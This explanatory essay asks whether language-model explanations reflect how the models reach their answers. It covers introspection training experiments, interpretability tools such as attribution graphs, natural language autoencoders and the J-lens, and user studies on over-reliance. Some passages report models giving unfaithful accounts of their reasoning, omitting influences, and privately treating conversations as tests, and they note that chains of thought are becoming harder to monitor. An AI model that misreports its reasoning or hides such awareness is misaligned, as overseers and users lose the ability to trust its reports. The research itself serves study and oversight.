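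The models then made new choices, which the researchers used to work out how heavily each model actually weighed each attribute. In separate conversations, the models reported these weights without seeing their earlier choices, so they could not infer their preferences from them. The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original versions of the models, which had not learned the characters' preferences, it was close to zero (0.10 and -0.01).

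Next, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They also rose for choices based on the models' existing assumptions about what a character would want, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

These experiments do not show whether models or people report their weights more accurately. Plunkett and colleagues suggest that trained models may be about as accurate as people, noting that the models' figures approach the 0.80 that people reached in a similar experiment with homes. However, the human figure is an average of correlations calculated separately for each person, while each model's figure is a single correlation across the weights of all the characters. People reported their own preferences and could remember the choices they had just made. The models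 reported preferences that researchers had recently given them, without access to their choices, and approached the human figure only after being trained on correct reports. The human figure was also much lower for films. Some of these differences favour the people and others the models.

The accuracy of the models' reports also does not establish that they were introspecting. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to choose as Macbeth would may have taught it, as a side effect, to describe Macbeth's preferences correctly. In that case the report would be accurate, but the process of choosing would not have caused it.

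### Looking for the cause of a report

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026), Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau trained Qwen3-32B, a model with public parameters, on the same kind of choices and tested it during training. At an early stage, the weights behind its choices already correlated 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with its choices. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose well but never learned to report accurately.

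A model can therefore follow a preference consistently before it can describe that preference, and some models may never be able to describe it. If a company trained a chatbot on examples that favoured certain courses, the chatbot might recommend those courses to the nurse but be unable to report that preference.

The researchers then looked for signs that the accurate reports were grounded. They made 32 pairs of models in which both models chose well for the same character, but only one reported its preferences accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained parameters contributed to its choices and to its reports, then compared the two patterns. A score of 1 would mean that the patterns matched perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. The models that reported accurately averaged 0.34, and the others averaged 0.08.

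The accurate and inaccurate reporters also differed in which of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers mattered most for their choices. In the accurate reporters, the parts that mattered most for both choices and reports were in layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, layer 38 still mattered most for reports, but layer 49 mattered most for choices. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the preference was stored in too late a layer for the parts of the model that produce words to use it.

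This is evidence that some accurate reports share a cause with the behaviour they describe, which researchers have rarely been able to test directly in humans. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so the method cannot establish whether a particular model's report is grounded. Some models that reported accurately had low scores, and Atkinson and colleagues think their reports may have been correct for unrelated reasons. The preferences were also far simpler than anything that would influence career advice.

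### Keeping explanations up to date

Developers keep changing their models, so an accurate explanation can go out of date. In *Introspective Coupling* (June 2026), Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain whether removing part of a prompt, such as a hint, would change their answer. They based the correct explanations on how each model behaved before this training. The training also penalised changes in behaviour, but each model's behaviour still shifted somewhat, so some of the explanations it was learning from went out of date.

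When the model's old and new behaviour called for different explanations, it usually gave the one that fitted its new behaviour, even though one would expect a model to repeat the explanations it had learned. In these cases, its explanation fitted the new behaviour 79 per cent of the time for quiz questions with hints, 82 per cent for judgements about personal conflicts, and 63 per cent for decisions to refuse a request. When the researchers removed the penalty, the model's behaviour shifted further and its explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new.

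Guo and colleagues also altered the model's internal activity while it answered the quiz questions. Alterations that changed its answer tended to change its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 for a model trained without the penalty. The close link suggests that the better explanations depended partly on the same computation as the answers.

In another test, they replaced all the training explanations with ones based on a different company's model. The new explanations agreed with the originals only 53 per cent of the time. The trained model's explanations still matched its own behaviour more closely than they matched either set, but their accuracy fell from 88 to 69 per cent.

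This is the most encouraging of the training experiments for users, because it suggests that a developer could change a model without retraining it to explain itself. However, Guo and colleagues trained each model on one narrow kind of question. Someone who asks a chatbot why it recommended accountancy wants an open-ended explanation, and Karvonen and colleagues' training had mixed results with those.

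### A report that changes when nothing else does

If a report describes a model's situation, it should stay the same as long as the situation does. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) tested this in March 2026 on GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. He gave them the impossible task of submitting data to a system that rejected every submission for a new reason. With each action, they had to describe their current state and rate it from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

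The models could also use a tool described as resetting their internal state and relieving strain, but it only returned a message that the reset was complete. After using it, the models' distress ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, though none of the 200 runs succeeded at the task. Before one use, Gemini described itself as "stuck" and rated its distress at 6. Afterwards, it described itself as "ready to continue" and rated its distress at 4. A tool with a neutral description produced smaller drops, and none for Claude.

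Szeider traced most of the effect to the tool's description. When he kept the soothing description but made the returned message neutral, ratings fell by 1.29 points. In two of the four models, the effect persisted even after he told them to ignore such language and report only on their progress.

The result has two limits. Szeider allows that the description might have changed some internal state that the models then reported correctly, much as a sugar pill can make a patient feel better. A distress rating is also not a reason for a decision. But the ratings were a poor guide to how the task was going, and they moved in the direction the wording suggested. If explanations of advice shift with wording in the same way, the nurse could get a more hopeful account of his prospects by describing the course in more hopeful terms.

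### What a user can infer

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) advise people to evaluate a model's reasons as arguments rather than treat them as a record of how it reached its answer. They argue this partly on the grounds that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. The evidence from Atkinson, Guo and their colleagues shows that this is too strong as a general claim. But those experiments involved specially trained models and simple decisions, so the advice is still sound for the chatbots people use.

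If the chatbot tells the nurse that accountants work regular hours, he can check whether they do. If they do, that is a reason to retrain, even if it played no part in producing the chatbot's answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but the danger depends on how a person uses it. The nurse can act on a sound argument wherever it came from, but he would be wrong to take the page of considerations as proof that the chatbot had weighed his case and that nothing else had affected its answer.

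He can learn more from what the chatbot mentions than from what it leaves out. If it writes that it gave weight to his dislike of night shifts, he has some reason to think this mattered and can ask what the answer would be without it. If it never mentions that he sounded keen on the idea, he has almost no reason to rule out that his enthusiasm affected the answer. Models often omit such influences from the chain of thought, and more often from the final answer, which may be all he sees.

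The nurse can also test the chatbot by changing the prompt and comparing the answers, which is better than asking it for its reasons. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can use a model can do this. If the chatbot can draw on his earlier conversations or his email, he should switch that off. He could then start a new conversation, give the same facts and say that he is inclined to stay on the ward. He should try each version several times, since the same prompt can produce different answers and even a missing comma can change one. If the advice follows his stated inclination each time, he will know that it reflects his mood more than his circumstances, whatever reasons the chatbot gives.

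The applicant cannot run this test on an employer's system, but the employer can. If the employer screens applications with a language model and copies the model's reasons into her rejection letter, the letter may misrepresent why she was rejected as much as a letter from a committee with a hidden bias would.

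## What interpretability research can tell users

An employer that tests its scoring program by changing one answer at a time gets a long list of scores, most of which would mean nothing to a rejected applicant. Researchers have several ways to turn such results into explanations. Some methods find changes to the application that would have led to a different decision, and others estimate how much each piece of information mattered. Interpretability research goes further and studies the model's internal computations. A loan decision simple enough to work out by hand shows how much the kind of explanation matters.

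### What to change

Suppose a lender uses this formula and approves anyone who scores at least 5:

score = 2 × (income in €10,000s) − 3 × (missed payments) − (debt in €10,000s)

Nadia earns €40,000 a year, has missed one payment and owes €20,000. Her score is 8 − 3 − 2 = 3, so the lender refuses her. A counterfactual explanation would tell her what could have earned her the other two points. There are at least three:

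| What would have been different | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An income of €50,000 | 10 − 3 − 2 | 5 |
| No missed payment | 8 − 0 − 2 | 6 |
| No debt | 8 − 3 − 0 | 5 |

All three are true. A lender that wants to send Nadia only one might pick the smallest change, but which change is smallest depends on how the lender compares income, debts and missed payments. In euros, earning €10,000 more is a smaller change than paying off €20,000. But if she is a teacher on a fixed pay scale with €20,000 in savings, she could clear her debt immediately, while a €10,000 rise might take her ten years. A salesman on commission with no savings might find it easier to earn more. Neither can undo a missed payment, though it may eventually drop off their credit records.

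She could also combine changes. With an income of €45,000 and a debt of €10,000, she would score 9 − 3 − 1 = 5. The lender cannot know which option suits her best, so it would do better to send several, or to give her an online calculator where she can try her own figures.

A counterfactual explanation changes one figure and keeps the others fixed, which is rarely possible in real life. Suppose Nadia borrows €10,000 for a course that raises her income to €50,000. Her debt is now €30,000, so her score is 10 − 3 − 3 = 4, and the lender refuses her again. The explanation was correct about the formula, but she needed to know how her plan would affect every figure in it.

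Sandra Wachter and others argued for counterfactual explanations in 2017, partly because such explanations could help people get a different result. Vaassen notes that Wachter and her coauthors avoided an openly causal reading of these explanations and did not say why people's ability to affect results matters. On his account, it matters because people need this ability to carry out their plans. By that standard, a counterfactual that Nadia could never act on is much less useful to her than one she could.

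### Which inputs mattered

To say how much each figure contributed to Nadia's score, the lender has to compare her with someone. Suppose its typical successful applicant earns €50,000, has never missed a payment and owes €10,000, which gives a score of 10 − 0 − 1 = 9. Nadia's score is six points lower. Her income accounts for two of those points, her missed payment for three and her debt for one.

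The missed payment made the most difference, but she can do nothing about it. She could get the loan by paying off her debt, even though it made the least difference. A letter that accurately gave the missed payment as the main reason for the refusal might therefore lead her to give up. The ranking also depends on whom she is compared with. If the typical successful applicant earned €80,000, income would account for eight of the twelve points between them and become the main reason.

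In a neural network, the effect of one input usually depends on the others, so researchers have to estimate how much each one mattered, which is harder than dividing up the result of a formula that only adds and subtracts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to do this for the words in a prompt. Perturbation methods delete or replace a word and measure how the output changes. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent the word. Shapley methods add the word to many different combinations of the other words and average the difference it makes. Users often see the result as highlighted text.

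Highlighting single words can hide how the model used them together. In one of Sun's examples, a model checks a claim against evidence, and the name "Rodney" appears in both. The match supports the claim, but highlighting the name does not show that the model connected the two mentions.

Deleting words to test whether they affected an answer can also mislead. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that language models sometimes still label a text as positive or negative after researchers have removed every word that expresses a feeling. The models may be relying on what they learned in training. So if the nurse deleted his complaint about night shifts and the chatbot still recommended accountancy, he could not be sure that the complaint had not affected the first recommendation.

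Sun judges explanations by their faithfulness, plausibility (whether people find them coherent and understandable) and utility (whether they help people do what they are trying to do). The letter about Nadia's missed payment would do well on faithfulness and plausibility but badly on utility.

### Explanations that fit the results but not the system

Now suppose the lender's real system ignores what applicants owe and deducts points for their postcode instead. Nadia loses two points for her postcode, so she still scores 3. People in her area tend to owe about €20,000, and people in areas with smaller deductions tend to owe less. A formula that uses debt would therefore reproduce most of the lender's past decisions, and a post hoc explanation program fitted to those decisions could easily report that her debt had counted against her.

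Nadia spends her savings on clearing the debt, applies again and scores 3 again. Without an explanation, she would at least have kept her savings. Moving to a postcode with no deduction would have raised her score to 5. If she had known that her postcode lowered her score, she could also have asked whether the lender was allowed to use it.

The explanation was wrong because it relied on records in which debt and postcode are correlated. The lender could have caught the mistake by re-entering Nadia's application with a different amount of debt, which would have left her score unchanged, and then with a different postcode. Nadia cannot run this check herself.

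Cynthia Rudin objects that post hoc explanations cannot match a complex model completely. This matters because a person who receives one cannot tell whether it matches the model in her case. Nadia's case suggests a deeper problem. The formula that includes debt could agree with the lender's decision on nearly every applicant and still give a false reason for every refusal that the postcode decided.

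Rudin wants institutions to use models that people can read in the first place, at least for important decisions. One of her examples uses three short rules about age, sex and previous offences to predict whether someone will be arrested again, and it is about as accurate as COMPAS, the program in Eric Loomis's case. If Nadia's lender had published a three-term formula, she would have seen the postcode in it.

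A readable model can still be unfair, and it may not predict as well as a complex one, so someone has to compare the two on each task. If the readable model predicts as well, a lender has little excuse for using a system that it can explain only approximately. But nobody knows how to write a chatbot as a short list of rules, so anyone who wants to know why a chatbot gave a particular answer has to study the neural network itself.

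### Features and circuits

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Many of these numbers come from units called neurons. Researchers once hoped to find a neuron for each concept, such as one that is active whenever the text is about cats. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains why they gave up on this. Neurons 1 and 2 might be active together for a cat, 1 and 3 for a chair, and 2 and 3 for bread, so activity in neuron 1 alone doesn't show whether the text is about a cat or a chair.

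Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a concept people can recognise. To find them, they train a second network to reproduce the model's activity using a much larger set of artificial neurons, only a few of which may be active at once. They then collect the passages of text that activate each neuron most strongly and label that neuron by what the passages have in common.

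Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a replacement model with 30 million features and traced how the features active on a prompt strengthened or weakened one another on the way to the answer. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of a circuit. A full graph is too complicated to read, so they removed the parts that made little difference and grouped related features by hand.

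The researchers gave the model the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. A graph describes only the replacement model, so the researchers also intervened in the original. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model had worked out the state as a step towards the city, although the graph also contained a shortcut that skipped this step.

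The same method shows how the model adds 36 and 59. One set of features responds to adding a number near 36 to one near 60 and leads to an estimate of about 92. Other features use only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they produce 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

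That is how schools teach addition, and Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned the explanation by imitating explanations in its training text. Its method of adding developed as training adjusted its parameters to produce correct answers, so the explanation need not match the method. Nisbett and Wilson similarly thought that people explain their choices using theories they share with the people around them.

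The model's explanation is unfaithful, but it is still a good reason to believe that the answer is 95. The circuit explains why the model wrote 95 but would not convince anyone who doubted the sum. The unfaithfulness hardly matters for addition, because anyone who can add can check the answer independently.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced a medical case, where seeing the circuit might help a doctor compare the model's hypotheses with her own. They described to the model a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under her ribs, and asked which other symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active even though the prompt never mentioned it. The pregnancy and the high blood pressure contributed most to activating them. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead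 suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts.

Other cases were less clear. For a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain, which is a sensible question, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model was comparing two possible diagnoses or responding to the more urgent one. They warn that such results do not make it safe to trust a model's medical answers without an expert.

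These examples are among the successes. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it revealed only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The replacement model is an imperfect copy, and the graphs represent its differences from the original as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a plain-language companion to this research, Anthropic acknowledged that developers do not understand how models do most of what they do.

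Features also turned out to be less precise than they first seemed. According to Astral Codex Ten, a feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text unrelated to religion, and different teams found different features in the same model. A user could not learn this from the label.

The outlook may be improving. In widely discussed work from November 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that individual neurons in recent large models are much easier to understand than researchers had believed. Goodfire counts a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles", and estimated that about 90 per cent of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important result but thinks people have exaggerated it, partly because the two figures in the often-quoted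 jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent are not directly comparable.

Goodfire also found that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in one kind of model increased its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. This suggests that the model relies mainly on relatively few neurons to process a given text, which should make circuits easier to trace. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders cannot tell whether the same is true of commercial models whose designs are secret. Even a complete list of what every neuron does would not explain the nurse's advice. Someone would still have to work out which neurons were active on his prompt, how they affected each other and which of them led to the advice.

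### Putting internal states into words

Reading an attribution graph takes a specialist, but several newer tools produce ordinary sentences, which seem to be what a user needs. *LatentQA* describes one approach, in which researchers train one model to answer questions about another model's activations. The training requires examples of activations paired with correct descriptions. Nobody has a reliable collection of these, so the researchers have to generate approximate ones.

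*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that does not need such examples. A natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into a short English text, and the reconstructor generates an activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the generated activation is close to the original.

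Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains why researchers check a text description of an activation indirectly, by testing whether a reconstructor can recover the activation from the text alone. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so they can't compare the description with the truth. If the reconstructor succeeds, the text must at least contain a good deal of information about the activation.

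The texts became more informative as training went on, and they revealed things that the model could have inferred about a user from the context, such as gender or occupation. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model treated a conversation as a test without mentioning this in its output, and they confirmed them by other methods. A tool like this might show the nurse that the chatbot had taken him for a much younger man, which he could not have learned from its answer.

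However, a text can pass the check and still be false. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that successful reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation, not that it describes it correctly. Two friends who both wrongly believe that a neighbour is a doctor can call him "the doctor" and both know whom they mean. Similarly, because the verbaliser and the reconstructor train together, they can come to use false descriptions that pick out the right activation. Šekrst and Geld compare this with people's reports about their own minds, which may also fail to describe the process that governs their behaviour.

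Some evidence supports this worry. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His system's descriptions were specific enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7 per cent of cases. Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the system could convert activations to text and back, not that the descriptions were good. Much simpler tools classified the same activations more accurately.

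Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that with more training, the explanations became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contained more details that the context did not support. Readers may struggle to tell the informative details from the invented ones, because both appear in the same fluent paragraph.

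Chen attributes this partly to the usual training, which has the reconstructor produce a single best guess. Two descriptions can fit quite different ranges of activations and still lead to the same best guess, and then training does not favor the more accurate one. Chen instead trains the reconstructor to model the whole range of activations that a description allows. In tests on three families of models, the descriptions stayed as useful, and the number of invented details grew more slowly.

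*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool meant to make mistakes easier to find. The tool first recreates the text that an activation came from, and a separate model then answers questions using only that recreated text. Anyone who doubts an answer can read the text it was based on. The tool recovered the gist of the original text up to 17.1 percentage points better than the best existing method, and its details up to 9.3 points better.

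Judging the texts claim by claim is another way to make them more trustworthy. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) counts a claim as faithful only if it is true of the activation and based on it. This is a stricter test than reconstruction, but it does not cover what the model then does with the information. The chatbot's activations might accurately represent the nurse's age without it affecting the advice. To find out, researchers would have to change that part of the activation and see whether the advice changed, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas with California.

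*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the J-lens, a method with a narrower aim. The J-lens lists the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given point, including some that never appear in its answer. To build it, the researchers measured how small changes in the model's internal activity affect what comes later, and averaged the results over a large amount of text. In *Circuits Updates* (October 2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey described a version that leaves out the noisiest measurements and more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they ask readers to treat this result as preliminary.

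Gurnee and colleagues found that a model can report and reason with only a limited set of concepts, while a much larger amount of its processing is automatic. They compare this with the human mind, where most processing also happens without the person's knowledge. If they are right, the J-lens could show the nurse something that the chatbot had in some sense considered but left out of its answer. It would be less likely to show him an influence that the chatbot could never have reported, such as a slight preference for whatever the user seems to want.

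### Who can use these tools

The people who build these tools have mostly turned to problems inside AI companies. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team used to focus on understanding neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how those interact. Over the past year, it has moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at other levels of detail. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) reports a similar move away from complete reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind.

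As models do more of their reasoning internally, their written reasoning will reveal less, and tools that inspect activations will matter more. This is one of Lindsey's reasons for wanting such tools, and it also concerns anyone who relies on a chain of thought. Claude Mythos 5.2, a new Anthropic model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey wants to use the tools to catch misbehaviour and investigate its causes. An investigator may need only one well-confirmed fact about what a model was doing when it broke a rule, which is more achievable than explaining every answer to every user.

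The nurse could not use most of these tools even if he knew how. They work on a model's activations, which can be recorded only by someone able to run the model, and the companies behind the leading chatbots do not publish the parameters needed to run them. He could download an open model instead, if he had a powerful enough computer, but what he learned about it might not be true of the chatbot that advised him. The chatbot's provider could run the tools and show him the results, but he would have to trust the provider to choose a good method and report what it found.

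He would also need help to interpret the results. Lindsey and colleagues admit that even specialists need time to learn their graph interface. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that the most faithful explanations are often the hardest for non-experts to follow. They suggest using language models to translate these into plain words, then checking the result, because the translation may leave out causes or add false ones.

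The public can try a few interpretability prototypes. Anthropic and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, offer natural language autoencoders for several open models. Neuronpedia also hosts a demonstration of the improved J-lens on an open Qwen model. Visitors can learn a lot about how language models work from these prototypes, but they can't use them to find out why a commercial chatbot gave them particular advice, such as to change careers.

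An earlier prototype came closer to what the nurse needs. In 2024 Yida Chen and others built a dashboard beside a chatbot that shows the model's running estimates of the user's age, gender, education and social class. The researchers read these estimates from the model's activations. The user can change an estimate and see how the answers change. In a small study, people liked having this information, and it helped them notice biased answers. The dashboard covers only these four characteristics, which the researchers chose in advance. But like a good counterfactual explanation, it is useful because users can act on what it shows without understanding the network.

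Suppose a perfect account of the mechanism showed that the chatbot's advice to retrain as an accountant depended on the nurse's dislike of night shifts and on accountants' regular hours. He could correct the chatbot if it had given his dislike too much weight, but he would still have to decide whether regular hours are worth leaving his patients for.

He also could not tell from the mechanism whose interests the advice served. If a college had paid the developer to favour its accountancy course, the features active during his conversation might represent the course as well taught and good value. They would look much the same if the developer had trained the model on enthusiastic reviews. The evidence of the payment would be in a contract and in the developer's training instructions, and the developer could disclose both without tracing the model's circuits.

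## Whether explanations help users judge for themselves

An explanation of the chatbot's advice helps the nurse's judgement only if it makes him more likely to follow good advice and less likely to follow bad advice. Even a faithful and clear explanation could fail to do this. Researchers were testing whether explanations have this effect before most people had used a chatbot, and the results are mixed.

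### Why trust is the wrong measure

People rely on a system appropriately when they accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, call accepting a wrong answer over-reliance and rejecting a right one under-reliance.

Suppose the nurse asks a chatbot 100 factual questions about accountancy courses, and it gets half of them wrong. These invented counts show how he might do with no explanation, a persuasive one and a useful one:

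| Explanation | Right answers accepted (of 50) | Wrong answers accepted (of 50) | All answers accepted | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| Persuasive | 40 | 30 | 70 | 60 |
| Useful | 40 | 10 | 50 | 80 |

With the persuasive explanation, the user agrees with the chatbot much more often but judges no better, because he accepts ten more wrong answers as well as ten more right ones. The useful explanation doesn't change how often he agrees, but he judges 20 more answers correctly. A company that measured only how often users agreed with its chatbot would choose the persuasive explanation.

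Counting correct judgements can mislead too. If the chatbot got 90 answers right and the nurse accepted the same proportions of right and wrong answers as before, the persuasive explanation would raise his score from 60 to 76. He would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and he could score 90 by accepting every answer.

Appropriate reliance matters for autonomy because a user who can tell good advice from bad is responding to the reasons for it, while a user who just agrees more often may be responding to fluent prose. But it is an incomplete measure of autonomy, because someone can sensibly decide to follow a reliable system without checking each answer, and someone who judges answers well may still have goals that somebody else steered her towards.

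### Experiments before chatbots

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran experiments in which 1,626 people either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but the AI in those studies did better alone than with human help, so people could improve by agreeing with it blindly. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people.

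People did better on all three tasks when they saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Adding an explanation brought no significant further improvement. On the beer reviews, for example, people were right 89 per cent of the time without an explanation and 88 per cent with one. Overall, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca and others, tested ways of forcing people to think, such as making them wait before seeing the explanation. These methods reduced over-reliance on the AI more than explanations alone did, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the methods also made people reject more right answers, and people did best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

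Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that people ignore explanations when checking one takes as much effort as doing the task. They ran five experiments with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit and was usually right 80 per cent of the time. Some people also saw its route as a highlighted line, which crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

The line made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest ones, where following a line is much easier than searching for the way out. Written directions such as "left, up, right" described the same route but helped no more than the answer alone. When the line changed colour after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

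So explanations can work, but a maze is an unusually favourable case because the explanation proves the answer. If the line reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right. In the nurse's case, the advice could be bad even if every consideration on the page were true.

### Explanations from language models

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of these explanations on 308 people. Each person answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, after reading an answer from an invented AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

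| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Questions people got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People accepted wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires.

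Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones. Contradictions may make readers more sceptical, but they still accepted most of the wrong answers. The comparison is weak because only three questions had contradictory explanations, and those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

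In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed school leavers difficult science and mathematics problems that they could not easily check, taken from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems came with answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, and half of the answers were wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers.

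| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Answers judged correctly | Said it helped them understand how the AI got its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | not asked |
| The model's reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| A summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
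| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments improve people's judgement, but their figures do not fully support this. People who saw the reasoning text accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, and they judged as many answers correctly as people who saw both sides. Each figure for wrong answers comes from only about 100 judgements, so a difference of seven percentage points could easily be due to chance.

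As the last column shows, people most often found the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written them afterwards. When people found the actual reasoning text helpful, they accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers and judged 55.8 per cent correctly. When they did not, they accepted 35.6 per cent and judged 66.7 per cent correctly. Feeling that they understood the AI made people trust it more, but it was a poor sign that the answer was right.

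Two other experiments produced contrasting results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. They did not improve people's accuracy, and persuasive explanations made people slower. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 72.5 per cent of LSAT questions correctly with a language model's explanations and 48.5 per cent with its answers alone. With the explanations, they also corrected more of the AI's mistakes, though still fewer than half.

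The kind of task may account for much of the difference. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the passage. A school leaver who reads an argument about advanced physics may have nothing to compare it with.

### Following a model's reasoning text

Even if a chain of thought is faithful, a reader can misunderstand how its parts fit together. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people could tell which sentences affected later ones in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B's reasoning about simple school mathematics problems. They removed one sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the removed sentence as having affected it.

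Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions about text written by an AI model, choosing which of four earlier sentences had affected a marked one. They could also see what the model wrote when the sentence that had the effect was missing, and the best performers earned a bonus. On average they were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Nobody scored above 48 per cent, and neither experience with AI nor spending longer on a question helped. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the most popular choice was right only 40 per cent of the time.

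In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The marked sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters," changed when the researchers removed "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." A reader might instead expect it to depend on the earlier sentence that gave the length of a sprint. The problem still gave the length, but without the remark, the model began the next sentence differently.

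This example also suggests a limit to the test, because a reader who picks the sentence about the length has understood the mathematics correctly and is wrong only about what made the model write the next sentence. Removing one sentence can also fail to reveal its influence if the same information appears elsewhere. The results show that people should not expect to see what caused an answer just by reading the text, even when the problem is easy. They do not show that people are unable to check a model's arithmetic by reading its reasoning. People scored higher on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning (37.8 per cent) than on Qwen's (20.9 per cent).

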